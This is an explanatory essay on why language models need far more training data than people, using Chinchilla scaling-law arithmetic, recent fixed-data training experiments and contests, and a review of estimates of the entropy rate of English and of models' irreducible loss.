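Earlier people discovered most of what we learn from teachers. Each generation learns what the previous one knew and adds to it, which anthropologists call cumulative culture. The boundary problem shows how much this can reduce the data each person needs. Suppose a person can handle only ten examples in a lifetime. The first person uses ten questions to narrow the boundary to an interval 1/1,024 wide. The second learns this interval from two taught examples and uses the remaining eight questions to narrow it to 1/262,144. After ten generations, the interval has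 been halved 82 times, which would take a lone learner 82 questions.

A count of the words or hours that one person learns from therefore leaves out nearly all the experience behind that person's knowledge. But culture can't by itself explain why language models need more data than people, because models also receive it through text. People often receive it in a better form, from parents and teachers who adjust their examples to what the learner already knows. If this accounts for much of the gap, AI developers can close part of it by preparing data better, without a new learning algorithm. Better preparation wouldn't remove the limit on discovering what nobody knows yet. The first person or machine to find the boundary needs about ten questions, though a teacher can then pass it on with two examples.

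## How much data larger models and better training can save

Besides choosing better examples, developers can reduce the data a machine needs by using a larger model or more computation per word, so that the machine learns more from each example. Both methods already exist, so they show how much of the gap between machines and people could close without any new idea about how brains learn.

### An infinitely large model

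Larger models need less data to reach a given loss. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel considers whether size alone could make models as data-efficient as people. He estimates that the best current models have about 5 trillion parameters and the brain has 100 trillion synapses, so making models another order of magnitude or two larger might seem enough. The Chinchilla law makes this easy to check because it has separate penalties for limited size, A/N^a, and limited data, B/D^b.

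Start with the cheapest model that reaches some loss. Compute is proportional to N × D, so a 1 percent increase in N costs as much as a 1 percent increase in D. At the cheapest point, both increases must lower the loss equally, because otherwise moving compute from one to the other would help. This gives

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size penalty is therefore b/a times the data penalty, and the two add up to (1 + b/a) times the data penalty. If N becomes infinite, the size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss returns to its old level. The number of tokens needed then falls by a factor of

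(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The data saving is a factor of about 8.5 with the original exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, and about 7 with the refitted ones. The saving is the same at every level of loss because the constants A, B and E cancel out.

Smaller increases in size save less data. A model 20 times larger, which would take Patel's figure of 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion, needs 4.5 times less data and 4.4 times more compute. A model 100 times larger needs 6 times less data and 17 times more compute. People learn from thousands to a million times fewer words than the largest models do, a gap of 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, and even an infinitely large model would close less than 1 of them.

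Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve, and says that other constants would not change the nature of the result. The refitted constants don't change it, but the exponents matter. If a and b were both 0.1, the saving would be 2^10, or about 1,000. The conclusion therefore depends on exponents that researchers measured for one kind of model, which read nearly all of its text only once.

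Some people doubt that the gap requires such a different kind of learner. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes it to a mixture of causes, including small models, unfair comparisons and the knowledge people bring to a new task. To show how much this knowledge matters, it cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. Players normally finished the game in under two minutes, but they took more than 20 when the researchers combined the main changes.

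In a comment on the essay, Byrnes objected that no known general algorithm can learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos and books. The essay's author agreed that a few ideas are still missing, but gave about a 60 percent chance that existing methods could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. This would take a greatly enlarged version of EZ-V2, a program that learns partly from imagined experience, and more than 1,000 times the memory of the computers in current Teslas. One explanation for people's data efficiency is that brains resemble language models with 100 trillion parameters. Byrnes accepts that this is coherent, but thinks neuroscience contradicts it. The scaling law also gives it little support, since it predicts only a 4.5-fold saving in data at that size. But the law describes models that predict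 text, so it doesn't show what a much larger system that plans and imagines could do.

### Is the brain undertrained?

Forethought used the same law to estimate how much compute a learner could save by having fewer parameters and more data than the brain. It treated each of the brain's 10^14 synapses as a parameter and each second of a 30-year life as a data point, which gives about 10^9 data points. The brain therefore has one data point for every 100,000 synapses, which makes it severely undertrained by the usual advice of about 20 tokens per parameter.

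With the original constants, the size penalty is 406.4/(10^14)^0.34, or 0.007, and the data penalty is 410.7/(10^9)^0.28, or 1.240, so nearly all the avoidable loss comes from a lack of data. Having a thousandth as many synapses would raise the brain's loss by only 0.07.

The model that reaches the same loss with the least compute has the same total penalty of 1.247, split differently between size and data. By the rule above, the size penalty should be 0.28/0.34 times the data penalty, so the size penalty is 0.563 and the data penalty is 0.684. Solving for N and D gives about 2.5 × 10^8 parameters and 8.4 × 10^9 tokens. Their product is 47,000 times smaller than for the brain, a saving in compute of 4.7 orders of magnitude. Forethought reports 4.5, and the refitted constants also give about 4.7.

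The model that uses less compute needs 8.4 times as much data as the brain, almost exactly the factor saved by infinite size in the first calculation. By this law, a learner with 10^14 parameters and only 10^9 data points is so large that more parameters would hardly help. The calculation therefore suggests that the brain uses an enormous amount of compute to get by with little data, and that a learner with 250 years of experience could be far smaller.

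But the calculation also equates a person with a model of about 250 million parameters. That model's loss would be 2.94, equivalent to a choice among 19 equally likely tokens, and a single V100 chip running at full speed could train it in a day and a half. Developers have trained many larger models, and a language model of this size can't do the work of an adult. If the law is this wrong about what a brain can do, there is no reason to trust its estimate of how much compute a better-proportioned brain would save.

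The result also depends heavily on what counts as a data point. If a person receives 10^11 data points instead of 10^9, in line with Patel's higher estimates for sensory data, the saving falls to 3.1 orders of magnitude and the equivalent model grows to 11 billion parameters. Forethought acknowledges that the brain might scale completely differently from a language model, and uses a range of 10 to 100,000 for this factor.

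Forethought still finds it very plausible that biology cut learning short, since animals don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years. This is a good argument, because collecting 20 data points for each synapse would take about 60 million years at one per second. An animal also has to survive and reproduce, so natural selection could favour a large brain that learns quickly over a smaller one that needs centuries. Machines don't have this time limit, so some saving in compute is likely. The argument doesn't show how large the saving would be, and a machine would achieve it by using more data than a person.

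### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited compute

The Chinchilla law can't predict what happens when a model is trained on the same text many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied this by limiting models to 200 million tokens of web text and allowing as much computation as would help. Two hundred million tokens is also Patel's estimate of how much language a person hears and reads by adulthood.

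Simply repeating the text has limited value. According to *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for about four passes, after which its value declines. In the formula they fitted, extra passes never do harm, but Kim and colleagues found that after enough passes their models memorised the training text and became worse at predicting new text. Extra parameters eventually had the same effect, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss from this standard recipe was about 3.75.

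A simple change, stronger weight decay, removed most of the problem. This regularisation method discourages memorisation by pulling a model's parameters towards zero. Kim and colleagues found that the best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this stronger regularisation, loss kept falling as models grew, along a curve that levels off at 3.43.

They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the 3.43 that the curve predicts for a single infinitely large model. One explanation, from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that each network learns only some of the useful patterns in the data, and separately trained networks happen to learn different ones. Kim and colleagues predict a loss of 3.17 for an ensemble of infinitely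 many infinitely large models.

They converted these losses into data by estimating how much text the standard recipe would need to match them. It would need 5.17 times as much to match the infinite ensemble. That figure comes from a curve fitted to the limits of other fitted curves, so it is less reliable than the measured result, in which five models of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The saving was similar in experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, which suggests that it doesn't disappear as the amount of data grows, but the largest models train on about 10,000 times more than that.

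An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members, but a single model trained on the ensemble's output can keep most of its improvement. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight generate text, then trained one model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of this and the original text. This method, called distillation, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. Even a model trained on text from a single teacher of the same size did better than its teacher, although the teacher had been trained only on the original text.

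Their largest figure comes from a different test, which continued the training of an already knowledgeable model on mathematical text. An ensemble that used 4 billion tokens scored higher than a model trained in the original way on 73 billion, which they report as a 17.5-fold saving. This comparison is less even because a good part of the improvement came from training on smaller batches of text, and the model with 73 billion tokens was not trained that way.

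### A contest to learn as much as possible from 100 million tokens

In February 2026, the research company Q Labs started *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a public contest with a similar aim. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Some tracks limit the training time on a machine with eight H100 chips, and another has almost no limit.

Mandal and colleagues, most of whom work at Q Labs, developed a method for this setting. During training, they repeatedly raise and lower the size of each adjustment to the parameters, saving a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Each new copy learns from the previous copy's predictions as well as from the text. They then use a small amount of held-out text to decide how much weight each copy gets in the combined prediction. Copies that are mediocre on their own but correct the others' mistakes often get more weight.

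For the baseline, they measured how well nanochat, an open program for training small language models, does with different amounts of text. Their own method reached a loss of 2.987 after 960 passes through the 100 million tokens. Nanochat would need 1.29 billion tokens to match that, or 12.9 times as much data. On three tests of science questions and everyday physical knowledge, the average score implied a 16-fold saving, but that figure is less precise because each test has a standard error of about one percentage point.

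| Experiment | Text available | Baseline | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one regularised model | 200 million tokens | tuned standard recipe | 2.1-fold measured, 2.3-fold at infinite size |
| Kim and colleagues, ensemble | 200 million tokens | tuned standard recipe | 3.75-fold measured, 5.17-fold at infinite size |
| Kim and colleagues, further training on mathematics | 4 billion tokens | original recipe with 73 billion tokens | 17.5-fold |
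| Mandal and colleagues, eight separate models | 100 million tokens | nanochat | 10-fold |
| Mandal and colleagues, full method | 100 million tokens | nanochat | 12.9-fold |

Mandal and colleagues report higher figures than most of Kim and colleagues', largely because they use a weaker baseline, nanochat. With 100 million tokens, nanochat reaches a loss of 4.73. Their own larger model reached 3.80 after one ordinary pass through the same text, and 3.37 after four. Measured against nanochat, four ordinary passes already give a 4-fold saving, so all their other techniques together contributed a further factor of about 3.2.

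The contest also shows how quickly the returns to compute diminish. According to Q Labs, an hour on the eight chips is 100 times the compute that nanochat uses for one pass through the text. Comparing the records up to early May 2026 with nanochat's losses gives these savings:

| Time on eight H100 chips | Compute, relative to one nanochat pass | Best loss | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 25 | 3.332 | 4.4-fold |
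| 1 hour | 100 | 3.195 | 6.1-fold |
| 2 hours | 200 | 3.144 | 7.5-fold |
| 272 hours | 27,000 | 3.001 | 12.1-fold |

Between the last two rows, compute rises 136-fold, but the saving in data grows only 1.6-fold. New ideas increased the saving with much less extra compute. In the one-hour track, entrants lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, which raised the saving from 3.9-fold to 6.1-fold, while training time rose only from about 47 minutes to 59.

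Byrnes thinks repeated passes over the same data are useful for a developer who is short of data, but somewhat off topic for understanding how people and machines differ. He argues that a person who replays a memory is mostly not paying attention to anything new, so replay replaces experience rather than adding to it. He is right that a child doesn't hear its whole childhood 960 times, but a machine doesn't have to learn the way a child does for us to ask how much outside data it needs.

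### Results with a child's amount of language

The BabyLM Challenge still limits training data to 10 or 100 million words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) estimates that 100 million words is roughly what a 13-year-old has encountered. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that entrants may make at most ten passes through the data but can use as much computation as they like. In the 10-million-word track, the 2025 winner on standard language tests learned by filling in hidden words, and its training method changed which words to hide as training progressed.

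*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a model, entered under the 2026 rules, that learned how to split words into tokens. Trained on 100 million words, it averaged 53.7 percent on six tests, compared with 50.6 percent for the organisers' GPT-2 baseline and 42.9 percent for guessing. It chose the grammatical sentence in 78 percent of pairs. It scored 55 percent on basic knowledge of the world, where guessing gives 50, and 22 percent on keeping track of objects in a story, where guessing gives 20.

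Converting a gain of three percentage points into a saving in data requires knowing how the baseline improves with more text. The scores do show that these models can learn much of English grammar from 100 million words, but not much about the world the sentences describe. A 13-year-old has learned both from the same amount of language, with the help of a body and senses.

In October 2026, Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that works on training AI with less data and computation, raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). The laboratory has no product yet, and part of its work is on getting more performance from each chip, which wouldn't reduce the data a model needs. The funding shows that investors expect large gains, but it isn't evidence of how large the gains will be.

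### How much of the gap is left

GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion tokens by Frank's count, 2,500 times the 200 million that Patel estimates for a person. If the 5.17-fold saving held at that scale, a model would still need about 480 times as much text as a person to reach GPT-3's level. With the 12.9-fold saving, it would need about 190 times as much. Fixed-data methods would therefore close roughly 0.7 to 1.1 of the 3.4 orders of magnitude between GPT-3's training text and a person's. These savings shouldn't be multiplied by the 8.5-fold saving from infinite model size, because the experiments already used models far too large for their data by the usual standard.

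Saving data this way takes far more compute. Mandal and colleagues' models processed 96 billion tokens over the 960 passes, about 75 times the 1.29 billion new tokens that nanochat would need to learn as much. They also ran a third of their layers five times for every token. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble probably made 16 passes with each of its five models, since they generally doubled the number of passes for ensembles. That comes to about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 11,000 times the compute of a model with the usual 20 tokens per parameter trained once on the same text. Scaled up in the same proportions, an ensemble trained on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10^29 FLOP, 80 times the training run that Forethought assumes for an AI able to automate AI research.

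*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most ways of closing the gap will need more compute than today's systems use, and the experiments so far fit that view. But more compute doesn't seem to be enough. The ensemble of Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens with about 1/7,000 of the 10^24 FLOP usually estimated for a human lifetime. If returns continued at the rate between the last two rows of the contest table, using the full 10^24 FLOP would reduce the data needed by only a further factor of 2.4. This is a long extrapolation from a few records, but it suggests that current methods would fall far short of a person even with the same amounts of text and compute. The rest of the difference would have to come from better algorithms, what people learn through their senses, or what they inherit.

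## The entropy rate of natural language

Someone who has read half a sentence can often guess the next word, but not always. Some uncertainty would remain for any predictor, however much text it had learned from or computation it used. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty per letter or word for a perfect predictor given all the preceding text. If we knew its value for English, we would know the lowest average loss a language model could have on English text, but not how much data or compute a model would need to reach it.

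### A language with two letters

Suppose a source writes only the letters A and B. After an A, it writes another A with probability 0.9 and a B with probability 0.1. After a B, the two letters are equally likely. In the long run, five-sixths of the letters are As.

A predictor that knows these frequencies but can't see the previous letter has an average uncertainty of

−(5/6) log2(5/6) − (1/6) log2(1/6) = 0.65 bits per letter.

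Given the previous letter, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits after an A and 1 bit after a B, which averages 5/6 × 0.47 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.56 bits. This is the conditional entropy given one letter of context. More context doesn't lower this, because each letter's probabilities depend only on the letter before it, so 0.56 bits is also the entropy rate. In general, conditional entropy falls or stays the same as the context gets longer, and the entropy rate is the value it approaches.

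A predictor with the wrong probabilities does worse. If it gives B a probability of 0.2 after an A, its average surprise rises to 0.60 bits. If it is overconfident and gives B only 0.01, the average is 0.73. This average is called the model's code length, because a compression program that uses the model's probabilities can store the text in about that many bits per letter. The excess over the true entropy is the average of log2(p/q), where p is the true probability of the letter that came next and q is the model's. This excess is never negative, so a model's code length on a long text is an upper bound on the entropy rate. A high code length may therefore only mean that the model is poor.

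The conditional entropy for short contexts can also be far above the entropy rate. Suppose another source flips a coin 1,000 times and then repeats the same 1,000 results forever. A predictor given the last 999 results does no better than chance, so the conditional entropy is exactly 1 bit for every context up to that length. With a context of 1,000 results, it drops to zero, which is the entropy rate.

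### From guesses to bounds

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, first measured the entropy of English from tables of letter frequencies. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Accounting for their frequencies lowers this to 4.14 bits, knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.3. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, but fluent readers know a great deal about which letters tend to follow which. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) used this knowledge to estimate the entropy with longer contexts.

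A reader saw a passage up to some point and guessed the next character, a letter or a space, until they got it right. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times, and the reader needed more than five guesses only eight times.

Shannon then replaced each character with the number of guesses the reader needed. The numbers contain the same information as the text, because an exact copy of the reader could make the same guesses and use the numbers to recover every character. To show how the numbers give bounds on the entropy, he used the example of a reader who is right on the first guess 60 percent of the time, on the second 20 percent, on the third and fourth 5 percent each, and on the fifth to eighth 2.5 percent each.

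The upper bound comes from treating each number as a random draw with these frequencies. The formula used for the two-letter source then gives 1.87 bits. The true entropy can be lower because the context often shows whether the next character will be easy to guess.

The lower bound is the entropy of the least uncertain mix of situations that produces the same frequencies. In this mix, the reader is certain of the next character 40 percent of the time. Another 30 percent of the time two characters are equally likely, 10 percent of the time four are, and 20 percent of the time eight are. The first guess is right in 40 + 15 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 60 percent of cases, and the other frequencies match too. The four situations have 0, 1, 2 and 3 bits of uncertainty, which average 1.1 bits when weighted by how often each occurs. Shannon proved that no source with these frequencies can have a lower entropy,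 provided the reader always guesses the most likely remaining character.

His main experiment used passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With about 15 characters of context, the bounds were 1.2 and 2.1 bits per character, and with about 100 they were 0.6 and 1.3. The common estimate that English carries about 1 bit per character comes from these results.

Shannon's experiment used only 100 guessed characters at each context length. The upper bound rose from 1.7 to 2.1 bits between the last two of the shorter contexts, although extra context can't increase the true entropy. People also guess imperfectly, which can push the lower bound above the true value. Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the bound was otherwise low enough to more than offset this. Mahoney later simulated the guessing game with a simple letter model whose true entropy he could calculate. With five letters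 of context, the true value was about two-thirds of the way from the lower bound to the upper bound. He expected it to be less than 60 percent of the way for real English, which would put Shannon's result below about 1 bit per character.

### Bets, word counts and compression

Guesses show how a reader ranks the possible characters but not how confident the reader is. Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, solved this by having people bet. The players divided their capital among the 27 possible characters, and the bank paid 27 times the amount on the one that came next. A player who put a share b on the right character therefore multiplied the capital by 27b. If a player starts with 1 and has S after n characters, the entropy estimate is

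(1 − (1/n) log27 S) × log2 27 bits per character.

Betting equally on every character leaves the capital unchanged and gives an estimate of 4.75 bits per character. At 1.3 bits per character, one dollar would grow to about 10^78 dollars after 75 characters.

*The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles* (Kontoyiannis, 1997) reports that the players bet on a 75-character passage from the same biography. Their individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits, and combining their bets gave 1.25 to 1.35 bits. In a long enough game, the method gives the true entropy if the players know the true probabilities, and an upper bound if they don't. But 75 characters is very short, and when Kontoyiannis applied a different method to five passages of that length by Jane Austen, the estimates ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits.

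Computers made much larger samples possible. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, built a model that predicts each word from the two before it, using counts from 583 million words. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, 500 samples of American prose with about 6 million characters, and got a code length of 1.75 bits per character. This is higher than the earlier figures, partly because the model was crude, as they admitted, and partly because it also predicted capital letters and punctuation, which Shannon left out. But the bound is more reliable, because the sample is large and the model was not trained on it. They stress the second condition because a model that had memorised the test text could give it a probability of one and a code length of zero.

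Compression programs give bounds in the same way. Kontoyiannis reports that Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, reached about 1.46 bits per character with a program that predicts each character from the few before it. Kontoyiannis instead estimated entropy from the length of the text at each point that repeats an earlier passage. If a search through the previous million characters (about 2^20) finds repeats averaging 10 characters, the estimate is roughly 20/10 = 2 bits per character. This estimate can be too high or too low. For the King James Bible, it fell from 1.46 to 0.92 bits as the sample grew from 10,000 to 800,000 characters.

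Other researchers have tried to estimate the limit from word counts alone. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (Han, Jiao et al., 2018) estimated the uncertainty about a word given the three before it at 3.46 bits for a large corpus and 1.50 bits for a small one. The best models of the time had code lengths of 4.55 and 5.96 bits per word. The paper's estimates are probably too low, because most four-word sequences occur only once in a small sample, which makes each three-word context seem to have only one possible continuation. By the paper's own theorem, even an estimate based on pairs of words can require a sample on the order of S²/ln S words, where S is the number of different words. For the larger corpus, that is about 4 × 10^11 words, but the corpus has only 740 million.

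| Source | Text | Bits per character | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Jefferson biography | 0.6 to 1.3 | bounds for 100 characters of context, from a small sample |
| Cover and King | 75 characters of the same book | 1.25 to 1.35 | upper bound, from a tiny sample |
| Brown and colleagues | 6 million characters of mixed prose | 1.75 | upper bound, from a large sample |
| Kontoyiannis | Bible, Austen, Joyce | 0.92, 1.77, 2.15 | estimates that could be too high or too low |
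| Han and colleagues | two word corpora | about 0.6 and 0.3, at 5.5 characters per word | estimates from too little data |

A compression program usually does better the more text it has processed, so some researchers extrapolate its results to infinitely long texts. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes one such fit, in which the rate after n characters is exp(A × n^(β−1) + h′), where β is about 0.88 and varies little between languages. With this exponent, halving the term A × n^(β−1) takes about 320 times as much text, so the extrapolated rate depends heavily on the choice of formula. This formula also can't give an entropy rate of zero, because an exponential is always positive.

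### Contexts of 10,000 characters

Language models can play Shannon's game with far longer contexts than people can. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2026), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek measured how code length changes as the context grows to about 10,000 characters. They used three published models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and one they trained themselves on much less data. They tested the models on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia articles, news, stories and poetry.

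With 100 characters of context, the code lengths for web pages were within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly up to 10,000 characters without levelling off, partly because the model could predict a growing share of tokens with near certainty. The three published models differed at short contexts but agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Wikipedia showed a similar decline. Poetry was harder to predict and seemed to reach a plateau, though its samples were only about 8,000 characters long.

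Text from thousands of characters earlier can therefore still help predict the next character. The researchers also found support for this without using a language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance in the text, and found that even characters thousands of positions apart are slightly related. In web text, this relation weakens slowly, roughly as the distance to the power −0.12.

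Most of the benefit of a long context probably comes from something other than the topic and style it reveals. If it came mainly from these, a model could treat the text as a random draw of words suited to the topic, and would predict better as it identified the topic more precisely. Scheibner and colleagues calculate that the uncertainty left once the topic was known would then have to be less than half a bit per character, which is very little for words drawn at random.

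The exact shape of the curves is less certain. The models may have seen some of the test texts in training, and Scheibner and colleagues say they can't tell whether differences between genres come from the texts or from the training data. The web samples also began near the start of each page, so a longer context meant a later position on the page. If pages end with standard phrases, the later characters would be easier to predict even without a longer context. This is less of a problem for Wikipedia, where the researchers cut long articles into several samples.

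The code lengths at long contexts are probably still well above the true entropy. When the researchers trained their own model, its predictions from short contexts soon stopped improving much, but those from long contexts kept getting better, so more training might lower the curve further.

### Could the rate be zero?

In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg plotted Shannon's results on logarithmic scales and found that about a dozen points lay close to a straight line. He concluded that the total information in n characters grows roughly as the square root of n (Dębowski, 2011, *Excess entropy in natural language*). Doubling the length of a text would then increase its information by only 41 percent. The information per character would fall as 1/√n and approach zero, so a predictor with an infinitely long context could be certain of every character.

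At that pace, an entropy of 1 bit at 100 characters of context would fall to 0.1 bits at 10,000. Scheibner and colleagues found a much slower decline. Their curves are compatible with a limit of zero, but also with a positive limit that contexts of 10,000 characters are too short to reveal.

Many researchers now prefer a weaker form of the conjecture, in which the information in n characters is

H(n) ≈ h × n + C × n^β, with β between 0 and 1.

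Here h is the entropy rate, which may be positive. The second term means that text keeps getting more predictable as the context grows, but ever more slowly. A tenfold increase in context shrinks the uncertainty above h by 68 percent if β is 0.5, but by only 24 percent if β is 0.88.

*Multiperiodic Processes* (Dębowski, 2023) describes artificial sources that show how both versions could arise. One source repeatedly picks a fact at random, choosing some facts much more often than others, and states whether it is true. The facts never change, so a reader who has seen a fact before can predict what the source will state about it. New facts become rarer as the text goes on, but the choice of fact remains random, so the entropy rate is positive. In another source, each number appears on its own regular schedule, and only the schedule's starting point is random. Once a number has appeared, its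 later appearances are predictable, and the entropy rate is zero.

English seems more like the first source. A newspaper reports events that earlier text doesn't determine, and the rate could be zero only if the new information per character kept shrinking forever. In 2011 Dębowski called complete predictability unrealistic, then added, "But we may be wrong." The evidence for a zero rate is weak. Hilberg relied on people's guesses with at most 100 characters of context, and later evidence from long repeated passages shows only that a different measure of entropy may be zero.

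Kontoyiannis's method can't settle the question either. The proof that it works assumes that, whatever the earlier text, every character has some minimum probability a fixed number of steps later. Any such source has a positive entropy rate, so the proof assumes that Hilberg was wrong.

Even if the entropy rate is positive, the lowest average loss a language model can reach depends on how much text it can use. A model that uses 1,000 characters of context can't have a lower average loss than the conditional entropy given 1,000 characters, but the limit may be lower for a model that uses a million.

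### Explaining the rate and testing the models

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) tried to derive the entropy rate from the way a text divides into parts. A story has a few main episodes, each episode has a few events, and so on down to single tokens. In their model, a passage splits at random into at most K parts, with every possible split equally likely, and each part then splits in the same way. For example, 10 tokens can split into four parts in 286 ways if some parts may be empty. In long texts, the uncertainty about the whole tree of divisions is proportional to the number of tokens, and the uncertainty per token depends only on K.

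To choose K, they had language models divide 50 stories from Reddit into coherent parts, and K = 4 best matched the sizes of those parts. With this value, the theory gives an entropy rate of about 2.5 nats per token. The code length of a large language model on 925 such stories was 2.56 nats per token, or roughly 1 bit per character. Children's stories had a lower K and a lower code length, and modern poetry had the highest of both.

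This striking agreement may be partly a coincidence. The tree describes only the sizes of the parts, and many texts could have the same tree. The prediction also depends on the choice of token as the smallest unit. If the splitting continued down to single characters, the same theory would give 2.5 nats, or 3.6 bits, per character, which is far too high. The theory also implies a fixed rate for long texts, but Scheibner and colleagues found no such plateau for web pages.

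*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) counts how often texts reuse strings of characters. The word "banana", for example, contains five two-letter strings but only three different ones, so it has two repeats. The paper compares 100 long texts from each of four GPT models with human texts of similar length. The counts show how fast the variety of strings grows as the strings get longer. On average, this growth was about the same for human texts of all lengths but faster for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which suggests that these models reuse earlier wording less than human authors do. However, the longest repeated passage in GPT-5's texts was, on average, about as long as in human texts.

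The difference doesn't affect upper bounds that come from testing models on human text, since any model gives a valid bound. But it makes the entropy of model-written text an unreliable estimate of the entropy of English. The study also doesn't show whether the entropy rate is positive, because it didn't separate any constant amount of new information per character from the part that shrinks.

### Which English?

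Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, not of a single text. Dębowski (2011) argues that there seems to be no correct distribution for natural language. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) raises the question of whether the distribution should cover one type of writing in one language or all types in all languages. The choice matters a great deal, since Kontoyiannis's entropy estimate for James Joyce is more than twice the one for the Bible, and Shannon's readers were generally worse at predicting newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than ordinary literary prose.

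The definition also assumes a stationary source, one whose statistics are the same at every position. Real text is not stationary, because documents have introductions and endings and English changes over time. An infinitely long context is also an idealisation, since even the complete works of Shakespeare contain only about 5.4 million characters. Researchers can still ask how well any predictor could do on a real collection of documents with a given amount of context, but the answer applies only to that collection and that amount of context.

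The most reliable numbers are therefore code lengths on large samples the model has not seen, such as Brown and colleagues' 1.75 bits. These are all upper bounds. Any value for infinite context depends on extrapolation. Shannon's 0.6 bits is the only figure here meant as a lower bound, but it covers one book and 100 characters of context, and it assumes that readers guess perfectly. The true value could be much lower with longer contexts, so nobody has yet shown how low a model's loss on English could go.

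## Irreducible loss and how close current models are to it

Measurements of English haven't shown how low a language model's loss could go, but the Chinchilla scaling law seems to provide an estimate. Its constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted as an estimate of the entropy of natural text. If they were right, subtracting E from a model's loss would give how much further that loss could fall.

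### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The entropy rate depends only on the text, but the lowest loss an architecture can reach also depends on how much earlier text it can read at once and how much computation it performs for each token. E is an estimate of that lowest loss, extrapolated from models whose losses are well above it.

The earlier language of As and Bs has an entropy rate of 0.56 bits per letter. Models that can't see the previous letter will never get below 0.65 bits, however large they are and however much text they learn from. A researcher who fitted a scaling law to these models would find a constant close to 0.65 and might call it irreducible, but letting the models see the previous letter would lower it by 0.09 bits.

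Part of Chinchilla's E is probably also uncertainty that a longer context would remove. The Chinchilla models read about 2,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 9,000 characters, and Scheibner and colleagues found that predictions were still improving at 10,000 characters.

Limited computation can also keep a model's loss above the entropy rate. A pseudorandom number generator expands a short starting number into a long string of random-looking digits. With unlimited computation, a predictor could work out the starting number from the first digits and then predict all the rest, so the entropy rate is zero. No practical learner can do this. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Wilson, 2026) calls such unpredictability time-bounded entropy and separates it from the structure that a learner with limited computation can pick up. Ordinary text has some too, as when a web page gives the product of two huge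 primes and then the primes. The product determines the primes, but a language model can't factor it in time.

The training method also matters. Kim and colleagues fitted a loss floor for a single infinitely large model, and their ensemble of three small models got below it.

### How much E depends on the fit

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss, E, at 1.69 nats per token, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues raised it to 1.82. Chinchilla's predicted loss is nearly the same under both fits, at 1.94 with the original constants and 1.97 with the new ones, but the avoidable part of that loss falls from 0.25 nats to 0.16.

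This happens because no model in the data is close to the floor. Over the range measured, a low floor with a slowly shrinking data penalty looks much like a higher floor with a penalty that shrinks faster. Some formulas don't include a floor. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted curves without one, so the predicted loss falls towards zero. They knew that real loss had to level off somewhere, but their data didn't show where.

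The Chinchilla law describes a training recipe from 2022, which developers have since changed. Taken literally, the law implies that pretraining had little left to gain by 2024. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A model trained with the 2022 recipe, with the same number of parameters and tokens, would be 0.13 nats above the irreducible loss using the original constants and 0.08 using the new ones. Halving that gap would take about 90 times as much compute using the original exponents and about 50 times as much using the new ones.

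### Nats per token and bits per character

To compare E with the entropy of English, we have to change the units. One bit is 0.693 nats, so 1.69 nats per token is 2.44 bits per token. If a token has 4.5 characters on average, this is

1.69 / (0.693 × 4.5) = 0.54 bits per character.

The refitted value of 1.82 gives 0.58 bits per character. The result also depends on token length. At 4 characters per token, the original E would be 0.61, and at 5 it would be 0.49, so the conversion adds as much uncertainty as the refit.

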